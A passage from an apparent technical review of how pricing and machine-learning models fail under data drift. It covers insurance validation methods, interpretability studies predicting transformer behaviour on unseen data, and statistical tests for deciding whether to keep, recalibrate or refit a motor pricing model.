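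The next task is to find the parts of the data with little exposure. Krúpová and colleagues draw a histogram of exposure under each curve, and error bars that show how much the curve changes when they refit the model to random subsets of the data. In the pneumonia model, the predicted risk appears to drop after age 100, but the error bars are wide because hardly any patients were over 95. The data contain no patients with heart rates between 40 and 120, apparently because staff had recorded every normal heart rate as 0, yet the heart-rate curve continues through that range.

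Both displays can miss places where there are no data. A histogram of one factor can't reveal an empty combination of factors. In the table of ages and driving experience, all four categories are well filled, but one combination has nobody in it. Counting exposure for pairs of factors would show this. Error bars can also be narrow where there are no data. Every refit of a tree ensemble is flat beyond a score of 100, so the refits agree as closely at 130 as at 100. Comparing the ensemble with a GLM exposes the uncertainty.

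The insurer can reweight its test data to test how the model would perform if the mix of policies changed. Each policy in a group gets a weight equal to the group's expected future share divided by its present share. Suppose electric cars account for 500 of 10,000 years of exposure, and the insurer expects their share to grow from 5% to 30%. Each electric car then gets a weight of 6, and each of the other cars gets a weight of about 0.74.

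| | Predicted frequency | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Electric cars | 10 | 12 |
| Other cars | 8 | 8 |
| Portfolio with 5% electric | 8.1 | 8.2 |
| Portfolio with 30% electric | 8.6 | 9.2 |

A shortfall of 1% in the present portfolio becomes 6.5% in the future one. But the observed frequency for electric cars comes from only 60 claims, against 50 predicted, so the gap could easily be due to chance. The model may predict too few claims for electric cars, and the insurer should collect more claims data before it advertises to their owners.

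D'Amour and colleagues call this kind of test a shifted evaluation and describe two others that are also useful here. A stratified evaluation compares accuracy across groups, as the first two rows of the table do. A contrastive evaluation changes one input, for example by raising only the bonus-malus score, and checks whether the prediction moves as it should.

Reweighting assumes that the risk of each kind of car stays the same, so it covers only covariate shift. For concept drift, the insurer has to assume a specific change and calculate its effect. For example, if electric cars account for 30% of claims costs and their repairs become 20% more expensive, total claims costs rise by 6%. Simple calculations like this show the insurer which assumptions could cost it the most. Reweighting also can't show how the model performs on electric cars if the test set contains none.

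The insurer should then run the same tests on several models with similar scores and look for customers on whom they disagree. Choosing the model with the best score by a fraction of a per cent would be a mistake if it behaves worse under a likely change. Finally, it should write down how it expects the chosen model to fail and where the first sign would appear. For the invented cases in this section, the record might look like this:

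| Change | Expected failure | First sign |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers with scores above 100 apply | Tree ensemble predicts too few claims | Applications |
| Electric cars reach 30% of the portfolio | Predictions up to 6.5% too low | Policies sold |
| Commuters work from home | Model A predicts too many claims | Mileage or traffic counts |
| Insurer stops requiring trackers | Too few thefts predicted | Insurer's own decision |
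| Repairs cost more | Severity predictions too low | Garage invoices |

An actuary who writes the record before launch can't later excuse a failure as unforeseeable, and colleagues who take over the model can use the record to see what to look for.

### Whether inspection can warn of losses

The obvious objection is that inspection shows what the model will predict, but the insurer's losses depend on future claims. Even a thorough study of the British motor models trained on 2016–2019 data would not have predicted the lockdowns or the inflation that followed.

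The objection is correct, but an insurer can benefit from inspecting a model without forecasting what will change. Inspectors would have seen that the severity model had no input for labour costs or repair times, so its predictions relied on both staying the same. Insurers could then have tracked hourly labour costs from the invoices they were already paying. Before most of the affected claims were settled, they would have known that the predictions were becoming too low, though not by how much, because car values and injury costs were also changing.

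How much inspection helps depends on whether someone recognises the assumption. Caruana and colleagues could see that the asthma pattern was dangerous because they knew how hospitals treated pneumonia patients with asthma. Without that knowledge, a lower risk for one group looks like any other finding. They were less sure about the patterns for chest pain and lung disease, and called for further investigation. They did not measure how many harmful patterns a careful reader would miss, so their case shows that inspection can work, but not how often.

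Some changes, such as the rise in older drivers' risk in the two-group portfolio, show up only in the claims. An actuary could note in advance that the model assumes a constant claim frequency for older drivers, but would still have to wait for the claims to learn that the assumption had failed.

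## Predicting how transformers treat unseen data

The checks in the previous section compare a model's inputs with its outputs. With a neural network, researchers can also record the numbers it calculates in between. Some have tested whether they can use these numbers, recorded on familiar data, to predict how the network will treat data unlike any in its training set.

Much of this work uses transformers, the type of neural network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A transformer splits its input into tokens, such as words or single symbols, and processes them in layers. Each layer contains several attention heads. In the language models discussed here, each head computes, for every token, a weighted average of information from that token and the ones before it. Researchers can print the weights to see which tokens the head drew on.

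### Two rules that agree on the training data

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), Li, Kaufmann and colleagues trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of up to 40 brackets. Two rules fit the training data perfectly. The counting rule accepts a string if it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The nesting rule also requires that the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones at any point when the string is read from left to right.

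| String | Counting rule | Nesting rule | In the training data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | Accept | Accept | Yes |
| `()))` | Reject | Reject | Yes |
| `())(` | Accept | Reject | No |

The last string has two opening and two closing brackets, but its first three symbols include two closing brackets and only one opening bracket. Li and colleagues kept all such strings out of the training data and used 1,000 of them as out-of-distribution data.

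All the models reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings. On the strings where the rules disagree, they behaved very differently.

| Layers | Models | Accepted every string (counting) | Rejected at least 90% (nesting) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 61 | 0 |
| 2 | 90 | 0 | 15 |
| 3 | 90 | 5 | 13 |

Another 18 models, all with one layer, accepted a string if it began with an opening bracket. They could not have used this shortcut on familiar strings, because it gets half of the invalid ones wrong. Li and colleagues suggest that the shortcut was left over from early in training and had no visible effect until the data changed. The remaining 158 models fell in between, some close to one of the two rules. Even with the same design, a different random starting point or order of the training data could change the share of rejected strings by more than 90 percentage points.

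### Reading the rule from attention weights

A model that checks nesting needs to record where in a string the closing brackets outnumber the opening ones, while a model that only counts brackets has no obvious need to. Li and colleagues therefore looked at the attention weights at the end of each string, where the model makes its decision.

In `()))`, closing brackets outnumber opening ones after the third and fourth symbols, so those two positions violate the nesting rule. Suppose a head gives the four symbols weights of 0.05, 0.10, 0.45 and 0.40. A threshold of 0.3 then separates the violations from the other two positions. Li and colleagues call a head hierarchical if a threshold can separate the two kinds of position, with the violations either above or below it, in at least 80% of the familiar strings that contain both.

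Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head rejected most of the out-of-distribution strings, as the nesting rule requires. The absence of a hierarchical head was less useful for prediction, since 32% of the models that rejected most of these strings did not have one.

Li and colleagues also tested the forecast on models they had held back. The table shows the AUC of each forecast, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. In the first column, the held-back models were chosen at random. In the second, they all share a combination of depth and weight decay (a penalty on large weights during training) that none of the other models had.

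| Information used | Random selection | New combination of settings |
|---|---|---|
| Presence of a hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General statistics of the attention weights | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, number of heads and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

When similar models were available for comparison, how a model was built predicted its behaviour better than its attention weights did. The random selection also included one-layer models, which never learned nesting and never had a hierarchical head, so part of the task was easy. Attention weights were the better predictor when the settings were new, but a score of 0.73 still means that the method would rank about one in four pairs of models in the wrong order.

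The general statistics, such as the largest weight, can be computed without knowing the nesting rule. But to interpret them, Li and colleagues had to train a classifier on models whose behaviour on the out-of-distribution strings they already knew.

### Seventy-nine models that form questions

The second experiment used 79 larger transformers that turn English statements into questions. A model given "My dog does like the ravens that do dance" should produce "Does my dog like the ravens that do dance?" It can do this by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front. In the training data, these were always the same word.

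Two rules for turning a statement into a question give different results for "My dog who doesn't sing does dance". Moving the main clause's auxiliary gives "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?", while moving the first auxiliary gives "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?" All 79 models handled familiar sentences perfectly, and they differed essentially only in their random starting points and the order of their training data.

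Li and colleagues looked for heads that put more than 0.2 of their attention on the main clause's auxiliary in at least 80% of familiar sentences. They found at least one such head in 59 models, and 76% of these models followed the main-clause rule on new sentences. The published figures imply that about 40% of the other 20 models did so too. The presence of such a head therefore helped predict whether a model would follow the rule, but much less reliably than in the bracket experiment. One likely reason is that the main auxiliary was also the first auxiliary in every familiar sentence, so a head that attends to the first auxiliary would meet the same criterion.

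### Patterns that predict a behaviour without causing it

To find out whether the hierarchical heads produce the nesting behaviour, Li and colleagues made every head in the bracket models give equal weight to all the tokens it could draw on, then tested the models again.

When Li and colleagues switched off attention, the result depended on the type of head. Violation-detecting heads always give more weight to the violations. Models with these heads followed the nesting rule less often after the intervention, as one would expect if the heads help to apply it. Sign-matching heads favour the violations only if the string ends with more closing brackets than opening ones, and otherwise favour the other positions. Models with these heads followed the nesting rule more often after the intervention, so the heads had been interfering with the rule even though their presence was a sign that a model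 would follow it. Switching off one head at a time gave the same result.

This reversal is of limited use for forecasting because it appears when Li and colleagues classify heads by their behaviour on the out-of-distribution strings, which an analyst would not have in advance. When they classify heads by their behaviour on familiar strings instead, switching off attention tends to reduce nesting for both types. A quarter of the heads that matched signs on familiar strings consistently favoured violations on the new ones.

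Switching off the predictive heads in the question-forming models changed the average result by less than one percentage point. The paper presents the reversal as proof that such cases exist, not as a general rule.

An attention pattern can help predict a transformer's behaviour without causing it, if the same training produced both. Motor insurers use speeding convictions this way. A conviction predicts accidents, but deleting it from the record would not make the driver safer. For the same reason, an analyst who finds a predictive attention pattern cannot assume that removing it will repair the model.

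The interventions' effects on familiar strings also poorly predicted their effects on new ones. Switching off attention reduced accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average but often changed behaviour on new strings considerably. The correlation between the two effects was 0.24. Li and colleagues suggest that the models had backup mechanisms that worked on familiar strings but failed on others. An engineer who switched off part of a model and saw no change in its test score could therefore wrongly conclude that the part did not matter.

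### Causal features and the errors of a language model

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion about causal methods in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. They tried to predict which answers from a single language model, mainly Llama-3-8B-Instruct, were wrong, rather than comparing models.

One of Huang and colleagues' five tasks is to find the name that occurs only once in a text such as "Anna and Ben were working at the shop. Anna decided to give a book to". Earlier research had found that language models compute, as an intermediate step, whether the answer is the first or the second name. Huang and colleagues located the part of the model's internal state that holds this intermediate result.

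Suppose the model answers "Ben", the second name. Huang and colleagues copy that part of the internal state into a run of the model on an older text about Carla and David, which it had answered correctly. If the model reached "Ben" by its usual method, it should now answer "David", the second name there. They repeat this with k older texts and calculate:

score = (1/k) × Σ (1 if the answer is the expected one, 0 otherwise)

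A high score predicts that the original answer was right. Huang and colleagues call this counterfactual simulation. They compared it with the model's confidence (the probability it gives to its own answer) and with probes, simple classifiers trained to recognise wrong answers from the model's internal values. The probes in the table use the last token of the prompt, a common choice that requires no knowledge of how the model solves the task. The first column of figures shows the model's accuracy before and after the change, and the others show AUCs for predicting its errors after the change.

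| Task and change | Accuracy | Best confidence score | Probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a price within a range? Different currency | 96% → 91% | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Which name occurs once? Chinese names | 98% → 83% | 0.77 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Which country is a city in? Different examples in the prompt | 90% → 78% | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Exam questions with a misleading extra option | 65% → 55% | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
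| Pretending not to know Harry Potter, longer passages | 97% → 96% | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.86 |

Counterfactual simulation did best in eight of the ten changed settings, and its average AUC was 13.84% higher than earlier methods' average. Its advantage grew with the size of the shift. In the task about cities, Huang and colleagues varied the country used in the examples. With Vietnamese cities, the model's accuracy fell by one point, and confidence and counterfactual simulation both had an AUC of 0.93. With cities in Suriname, accuracy fell by 18 points and the AUC of confidence dropped to 0.74, while the AUC of counterfactual simulation stayed at 0.93.

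The method needs a good account of how the model solves the task. For the exam questions, which range from algebra to international law, Huang and colleagues knew only how the model selects one of the options. On unchanged questions, causal methods did no better than confidence. The researchers also chose changes that made the model less accurate but left the right answers the same.

### Whether the two studies conflict

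The two sets of results are compatible because Li and colleagues forecast which of many models will follow a certain rule, while Huang and colleagues forecast which of a single model's answers will be wrong. An indicator can distinguish between models without distinguishing any one model's right answers from its wrong ones.

The sign-matching heads are a counterexample, at least across a population of models, to Huang and colleagues' claim that only features a model uses to make its predictions can reliably signal its behaviour. Some of Huang and colleagues' own results also count against this claim. In their task about cities, a probe of internal numbers with no causal role in the answer still had an AUC of 0.84 after the examples changed. They also found features in early layers that had strong causal effects but predicted errors only weakly. Their evidence supports preferring causal features,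 especially under large shifts, but doesn't rule out using others.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, offer a way to distinguish such claims. Observing a pattern shows that it accompanies a behaviour, while intervening on it shows that the change affects the behaviour under the conditions tested. Neither establishes that the relation holds for new inputs, an assumption that can fail badly, as the correlation of 0.24 shows.

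Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, compared the internal pathways that image classifiers use for the same object in different styles of picture. Their measure's ranking of 48 models had a correlation of 0.88 with the models' accuracy on a new style, against 0.58 for the best of three measures that compare only internal activity. A ranking can help a user choose between models, but it does not estimate how much accuracy the chosen model will lose.

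In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to predict how edits to a prompt would change a language model's behaviour. Agents with tools for reading the model's internal activity did no better than agents that only read the transcript.

### What an insurer could use

An insurer could afford the computing needed to repeat the bracket experiment with its own pricing data, since Li and colleagues trained their models in only about 25 hours on a modern AI chip. The other conditions would be harder to meet. They knew both rules in advance, could create as many strings as they liked on which the rules gave different answers, and could check how hundreds of models behaved on those strings. An insurer normally has a few models of different designs, and learns about their errors one year of claims at a time.

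If an insurer knows the alternative rule, it can usually just give each model a case that distinguishes the two rules, such as the previous section's commuter with low mileage. Inferring the models' prices from attention weights would add nothing. An insurer that hasn't thought of the alternative won't know which attention pattern to look for.

Internal signs could be more useful for inputs that are hard to make up in advance, such as photographs of damage or long claim notes. For example, an insurer might use a language model to tell from each note whether the claimant has hired a lawyer. If a new claims department writes in a different style, a method like Huang and colleagues' could pick out the notes the model has probably misread, so that staff could check those first. Someone would first have to work out how the model performs this task, and nobody has tested the method on insurance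 documents.

Neither method would detect concept drift, because a model's internal calculation for a given driver stays the same when that driver's risk changes. In both studies, the correct answer for each input did not change.

Huang and colleagues' results also don't show that a pricing model should use only rating factors that cause accidents, because their causal features are causes of the model's output rather than of accidents. *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024) tested causes of the outcome itself on many tabular datasets and found no practical way to use them to improve accuracy in new settings.

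### Pretrained models and different deductibles

Insurers are more likely to buy transformers than to train them. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (Blier-Wong, 2026) reviews the uses of foundation models, which developers train on broad data so that others can reuse them for many tasks. Months before payments rise, a language model might detect from a claim note that an injury has worsened, and its output could feed into the model that estimates the claim's final cost. That would shorten the outcome delay for some changes.

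Other foundation models, such as TabPFN, work directly on tables. TabPFN was trained on many simulated datasets. An insurer gives it a table of past policies with their claims and a list of new policies, and it predicts claims on the new policies without further training. Blier-Wong cites a comparison on French and Belgian motor data in which TabPFN did not consistently beat GLMs or XGBoost and needed much more computation.

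Such a model may also misinterpret insurance data. Blier-Wong warns that a model designed for complete, independent rows may transfer poorly to claims that are still developing or subject to deductibles and limits. A deductible is the part of each loss that the customer pays, and a limit is the most the insurer will pay. Suppose four accidents cause damage of £200, £400, £1,000 and £2,400.

| | Deductible of £300 | Deductible of £500 |
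|---|---|---|
| Insurer's payments | £0, £100, £700, £2,100 | £0, £0, £500, £1,900 |
| Paid claims | 3 | 2 |
| Average paid claim | £967 | £1,200 |
| Average cost per accident | £725 | £600 |

With the higher deductible, claim frequency is a third lower and severity is 24% higher, although the accidents are identical. A model that was trained on the first portfolio and does not have the deductible as an input would predict costs 21% too high for the second. For that model, the difference is concept drift, and the insurer can calculate it from the contracts before any claim arrives.

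The opposite transfer is harder because records from the portfolio with the £500 deductible don't include the £400 accident. From those records alone, the insurer can't calculate the £100 it would have paid under the lower deductible, so it needs other data or an assumption about small losses. Blier-Wong recommends separating what a model has learned about losses from the terms of the contract, so that an insurer can change the terms and still reuse what the model has learned.

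An insurer might test how a pretrained language model would have handled the 2020 lockdowns by giving it only claim notes written before 2020. But a model trained in 2026 has already learned about the pandemic from other text. Its results could therefore look better than those of any model available at the time, and they would be a poor guide to how it will handle the next unexpected event.

### Changes made by the provider

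An insurer that rents a model is also exposed to changes it does not control. Blier-Wong notes that a provider can alter the amount of computation behind each answer, or other settings, without changing the version name that customers see. The insurer's earlier tests may then overstate the quality of the service it now receives. If the provider supplies only answers, the insurer cannot inspect attention weights or internal states.

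Blier-Wong recommends using a fixed version of the model where possible, and comparing old and new versions on the same inputs before switching. An insurer could also check for unannounced changes by submitting the same old claim notes every week. Suppose the model normally finds a lawyer in 117 to 123 of 1,000 notes, because its answers vary slightly from run to run. If it then finds one in 150 of them, the claims cannot explain the increase, because the notes are the same. This check needs no new outcomes, so it can reveal the change before any loss arrives. A second supplier may not help, because both services may rely on the same underlying model.

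The fixed notes would not reveal changes in the insurer's own business, and the right response depends on the change. If repairs become more expensive, an image model may still describe the damage correctly, and the insurer then only needs to recalibrate the model that estimates cost from damage. If the insurer starts to cover a type of building that was missing from the image model's training data, it may have to train the image model further. If its staff begin to write their notes differently, it may only need to change how it prepares the text. Blier-Wong adds that an insurer can distinguish a change in its portfolio from a change by the provider only if it knows which version of the external model it was using.

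## Testing a French motor pricing model for drift

After a year's claims are in, a motor insurer can test directly whether its pricing model still fits. Brauer and colleagues, two of whom work for the insurer Allianz, propose a series of statistical tests for this and try them on a French portfolio with simulated drift. The insurer is meant to use the results to decide whether to keep the model, recalibrate it or refit it.

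### The decision each year

In the example, the insurer builds a model in 2024 from the claims of 2020 to 2023 and uses it to set prices for 2025. During 2025, the claims data for 2024 become available, and the insurer has to choose a model for 2026. The 2024 claims weren't used to build the current model, so they are a fair test of it. They also arrive while the 2025 prices are still in use, so the insurer can find an error without waiting for claims on policies sold at those prices. A change that begins in 2025 will not show up until the next year's test.

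Refitting a model every year can make some customers' prices jump even though their risk is the same, especially in segments with few policies. This happens because rating factors are correlated, so a refit can move weight from one factor to another by chance. Building and checking a new model also takes months, so many insurers update each model on a fixed schedule, such as every one or two years. They may then spend months replacing a model that still works while another deteriorates.

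### Measuring how well a model ranks policies

The Gini score starts from a curve called the cumulative accuracy profile, or CAP. The analyst sorts the policies from the highest prediction to the lowest. CAP(a) is the share of all claims that come from the first fraction a of the exposure. A model that ranks policies at random gives a diagonal line, with an area of 1/2 below it. The score compares the model with a perfect ranking, which puts every policy that had a claim ahead of every policy that did not:

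Gini score = (area under the model's CAP − 1/2) / (area under the perfect CAP − 1/2)

In the two-group portfolio, young drivers make up 20% of the exposure and have 2 of the 6 claims per 100 years. The curve therefore rises to 33% of claims at 20% of exposure and then more slowly to 100%, and the area under it is 0.567. If the six claims fall on six different one-year policies, the perfect curve reaches 100% at 6% of exposure and has an area of 0.97. The Gini score is 0.067 / 0.47, or 0.14. No model that uses only the driver's age group could do better, because nobody can tell from age group alone which drivers will crash.

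If everyone's risk rises by 10%, each group's share of the claims stays the same, so the curve and its Gini score don't change. Wüthrich (2022), in *Model Selection with Gini Indices under Auto-Calibration*, shows that the model with the highest Gini score can therefore be the wrong choice. The score is reliable only for comparing models whose prices match average claims among policyholders charged the same price, so an insurer needs to test the price level separately.

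The Gini score can also fall when the ranking is still correct, because the groups' claim frequencies have moved closer together. If older drivers' frequency rises from 5 to 6.25, young drivers have 2 of 7 claims, or 29%, and the score drops to 0.09, although the model still ranks young drivers first.

### Measuring whether prices match claims

Auto-calibration, under which each price group pays for its own claims, has this formula:

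E[Y | prediction] = prediction

Y is the observed claim frequency. Multiplying every price by 7/6 in the two-group portfolio did not satisfy the definition, because older drivers still paid too little. Charging everyone for 7 claims would satisfy it, and *Universal Inference for Testing Calibration and Specification of Mean Estimates* notes that the same is true of any model that predicts the overall average. However, an insurer cannot use such a model to identify who is risky.

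To measure departures from auto-calibration, Brauer and colleagues use the deviance, a standard measure of error. For claim frequency it is:

deviance = (2 / total exposure) × Σ v × [m − y + y log(y / m)]

Here v is a policy's exposure, y its observed frequency and m its predicted frequency. The logarithmic term is zero for a policy without claims. A driver insured for one year with a predicted frequency of 0.05 adds 0.10 to the sum if they make no claims and 4.09 if they make one.

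A decomposition that the meteorologist Allan Murphy published in 1973 splits the deviance into three parts:

deviance = uncertainty − discrimination + miscalibration

Uncertainty is the deviance of a model that predicts the overall average for every policy. For the other two terms, the analyst corrects each prediction by replacing it with the observed average among policies that share it. Discrimination is uncertainty minus the deviance of the corrected predictions. Miscalibration is the deviance of the original predictions minus that of the corrected ones. The table shows the results for the two-group portfolio, multiplied by 100. They assume one-year policies with at most one claim each.

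| | At training | After older drivers' risk rises |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | 33.76 | 37.23 |
| Discrimination | 0.58 | 0.29 |
| Miscalibration | 0 | 0.23 |
| Deviance | 33.18 | 37.17 |

The deviance rises by 4.0, but 3.5 of that comes from the uncertainty term, which grows because there are more claims. An insurer that tracked the raw deviance would mostly be tracking the number of claims. The miscalibration term isolates the part that comes from wrong prices.

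A real model has thousands of different predictions, with few policies at each, so the analyst has to estimate the corrected values. Brauer and colleagues use isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting curve that never falls as the prediction rises. It merges neighbouring groups whose observed frequencies are in the wrong order. If three equally large groups have observed frequencies of 5, 7 and 6, it gives them 5, 6.5 and 6.5.

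The estimate is imprecise. Wüthrich (2026), in *A Practical Guide on Graphical Model Validation*, tested isotonic regression on simulated data with a true miscalibration of 1.23 thousandths. One way of calculating the miscalibration gave 0.99 and another gave 1.26. Brauer and colleagues use the second, which tends to be too high because it fits the curve and measures the improvement on the same policies.

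They then divide miscalibration into a global and a local part. For the global part, the analyst fits a correction with only two numbers:

corrected frequency = exp(b0) × (old prediction)^b1

The first number, b0, raises or lowers all predictions. The second, b1, stretches the differences between them if it is above 1 and shrinks them if it is below 1. Global miscalibration is how much this correction reduces the deviance, and local miscalibration is how much further isotonic regression reduces it.

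"Global" errors therefore include more than a uniform rise. In the two-group portfolio, setting b1 to 0.68 and choosing a suitable b0 changes the predictions from 10 and 5 to 10 and 6.25. The whole error would count as global, and this correction would fix it without a refit.

### From test results to an action

The procedure starts with policies from the training period that the insurer held back when it fitted the model. The analyst draws a random sample of the same size from them, with replacement, and calculates the Gini score. Repeating this many times, a method called the bootstrap, gives an average score and a standard deviation. The analyst then calculates the model's score on the new year's policies and converts the difference into standard deviations:

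z = (new Gini score − old average) / old standard deviation

A z of −1 means that the model ranks the new policies one standard deviation worse than the old ones, which gives a two-sided p-value of 0.32. The standard deviation shrinks sharply with more data. In the French portfolio it is 0.14 for 500 policies, 0.031 for 10,000 and 0.012 for 67,801. With 500 policies, a drop from the usual score of about 0.28 to 0.14 would be only one standard deviation.

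The calibration tests use only the new data. The analyst simulates claims many times, assuming the model's predictions are right, and calculates the global miscalibration of each simulated set. The p-value is the share of simulated values that are at least as large as the real one. The test for local miscalibration works the same way. The simulated values contain the same upward bias as the real one, so the bias does not by itself cause alarms.

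| Ranking test | Local calibration | Global calibration | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change found | No error found | No error found | Keep |
| No change found | No error found | Error found | Recalibrate |
| No change found | Error found | Either result | Refit |
| Worse ranking found | Either result | Either result | Refit |

The ranking test comes first because isotonic regression takes the model's order of policies as given. If that order is poor, the local term can be negative, which is a warning sign. But a ranking test that finds no change does not prove that the order is right, particularly in a small portfolio.

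### Drift in the French portfolio

Brauer and colleagues used a public dataset of French motor liability policies, with 610,206 policies for training and 67,801 for testing. They fitted a GLM to the real claims and treated it as the truth. They then kept the real policyholders but replaced their claims with random draws from the GLM's predictions. They trained a second GLM on these simulated claims, leaving out population density and the interaction between the driver's age and bonus-malus score. This second GLM represents an insurer's model, which never has all the relevant information.

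Before any drift, this model predicted a frequency of 7.39% on the test policies, and the simulated frequency was 7.19%. That is about 70 fewer claims than predicted, out of about 2,660. Chance typically moves such a count by about 50, and the calibration test correctly found no significant error (p = 0.56).

The first set of experiments made risk rise with age for drivers over 30 by multiplying their true claim frequency by 1 + s × (age − 30) / age. With s = 0.3, a driver of 60 has 15% more claims and a driver of 40 has 7.5% more. The policyholders stayed the same. The "best possible" column gives the score of the model that generated the new claims.

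| s | Rise at age 60 | Insurer's Gini score | Best possible | z | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0.289 | 0.291 | 0.49 | 0.624 |
| 0.3 | 15% | 0.268 | 0.275 | −1.29 | 0.198 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 0.256 | 0.272 | −2.31 | 0.021 |
| 0.8 | 40% | 0.255 | 0.286 | −2.42 | 0.016 |

The test detects the two larger changes at the usual 5% level but misses the smallest. Total claims also rise in these experiments, because drivers over 30 have more accidents and nobody has fewer, so an insurer that saw no change in ranking might find a global error and recalibrate when it needed to correct its prices for different ages. Brauer and colleagues report no calibration tests for these cases, so it is unclear whether the local test would have prevented this mistake.

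How much a refit could recover depended on s. With s = 0.3, the insurer's score fell by 0.021 and the best possible score fell by 0.016. Even a perfect refit would have left about three-quarters of the drop, because the claims had become harder to rank. With s = 0.8, the best possible score fell by only 0.005, so a refit could have recovered most of the loss. The ranking test cannot distinguish the two cases, because an insurer never knows the best possible score. Ji and colleagues found the same weakness in tracking an old health model's AUC.

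In another experiment, claim frequency rose by 10% for every policyholder. The ranking test correctly detected no change (p = 0.716), while the calibration test detected a clear error (p = 0.004). When Brauer and colleagues tested the two parts of calibration separately, the global error was significant (p < 0.001) and the local error was not (p = 0.289). The rule therefore leads to recalibration, which is correct here. The portfolio's total claims alone would have revealed the rise, because a 10% increase is about five times the typical chance variation. The ranking and local calibration tests also suggest that nothing else changed.

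### Why 5% may be too strict

Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05. Brauer and colleagues argue that this is a poor default for monitoring, because a false alarm leads to an unnecessary review, whereas a missed change leaves a bad model in use, and the insurer may lose money on every policy it underprices. They suggest that a threshold of 0.32 or higher may be more suitable, but deliberately don't recommend a fixed value.

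If the smallest drift in the table has a typical z of −1.29, a test at 0.05 would miss it about 75% of the time, and a test at 0.32 about 37% of the time. The looser threshold also raises false alarms from 5% to 32% of years without drift. If such a drift occurs in one year out of five, the looser threshold is worthwhile when missing the drift costs at least three times as much as an unnecessary review, which is probably the case for a large portfolio.

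An insurer that ran all three tests could expect more false alarms than these figures suggest. If the tests were independent and each was run at 0.32, the insurer would get at least one false alarm in 69% of years without drift (1 − 0.68³).

The ranking test also treats the old average as exact. If the insurer estimates it by resampling one set of real claims, that average is about as uncertain as the new score. The difference between two independent samples of equal size then has a standard deviation about 1.4 times what the formula assumes. A test at the 5% level would raise a false alarm about 17% of the time, and a test at the 32% level would do so about 48% of the time. Averaging the old score over several years of held-back policies would reduce the problem.

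The test also raises an alarm when the Gini score improves. An insurer that cares only about deterioration can limit alarms to negative values of z, which halves the false alarms at the same cut-off.

### When the data change shape

Insurers often split a policy's record into several rows, for example when it renews in the middle of a year or when a database allows only one claim per row. Brauer and colleagues tested an extreme version, giving each claim its own row with one day of exposure and putting the rest of the policy's exposure in another row. The total claims, total exposure and fitted GLM were unchanged, but the Gini score fell from 0.289 to 0.277 and the deviance (times 100) rose from 42.0 to 120.6.

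The deviance jumps because one claim in one day is a frequency of 365 a year. Suppose a driver predicted to have 0.07 claims a year has one claim in a year. The policy adds 3.5 to the summed deviance if it is a single row, and 15.3 if it is split into 364 days without a claim and one day with a claim.

The Gini score falls for a different reason. The model's own curve stays the same, but the score compares it with the curve of a perfect ranking, which is now harder to match. A perfect ranking can now put the single days with claims first, so its curve rises almost vertically.

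If the old data had one row per policy and the new data were split in this way, the score would fall by about one standard deviation even without any drift. At a threshold of 0.32, a change in the database could trigger a refit.

Brauer and colleagues warn that the calibration tests can also give misleading results. For a claim-frequency model, the miscalibration term should not change, because the extra deviance is the same for the original and corrected predictions and cancels out. The simulations used to judge that term could still change, since they depend on how widely the outcomes in the rows vary. Combining the rows for each policyholder before testing, in both the old and the new data, fixes this.

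Using the training data instead of held-back policies also causes false alarms, because it makes the old score look too stable. Switching software can have a similar effect, because packages calculate the Gini score differently when policies have equal predictions or different exposures. The insurer should therefore use the same code every year.

### What the yearly tests can miss

The experiment tests the method under favourable conditions. The analysts knew what had changed, the claims followed the distribution the model assumes, and the same policyholders appeared before and after. In a real portfolio, the mix of policyholders changes every year, and that alone changes the Gini score. If the share of young drivers in the two-group portfolio rises from 20% to 40%, the score rises from 0.14 to 0.18, even though the risk within each group stays the same. Such a rise could hide a real loss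 of ranking ability. Brauer and colleagues therefore tell users to choose new policies with a mix similar to the old ones. This makes the test fairer, but it can leave out the customers the insurer has only just begun to attract.

The tests also need complete claims data, because late reporting can hide a rise in risk. The experiment covers only claim frequency. Severity varies much more from claim to claim, so the same tests would probably need more data to detect a change of the same size.

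Another difficulty is that accidents can shorten policies because, as Wüthrich points out, customers often replace the car after an accident and cancel. Suppose one driver has no claims in a full year and another has one claim and leaves after three months. The average of their yearly frequencies is (0 + 4) / 2 = 2, but together they had one claim in 1.25 years, a frequency of 0.8. Weighting by exposure gives 0.8, the frequency that premiums have to cover. Brauer and colleagues use these weights but assume that a policy's expected frequency does not depend on how long it lasts.

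Even with unlimited data, all three tests would miss some changes. Suppose city drivers and country drivers both have a predicted frequency of 5, and there are equally many of each. If the true frequency rises to 6 in the city and falls to 4 in the country, the average at that price is still 5, so the calibration tests detect no error. The ranking test detects none either, because the model gives both groups the same rank and their combined share of claims is unchanged. As in the health study, an average can conceal errors for a sub-population. A refit would correct these prices, but under the rule the insurer would keep the model.

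An insurer could find such changes by training a new model and comparing it with the old one on the same policies. This comparison is also more sensitive, because both models predict the same claims, so most of the chance variation cancels. Wüthrich compared two machine-learning models on the real claims of the French test policies. Their deviances were 44.62 and 44.37. The difference was only about 0.5%, but it was more than four times its standard deviation. The insurer would not have to change any prices unless the new model was clearly better.

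### Checking every month

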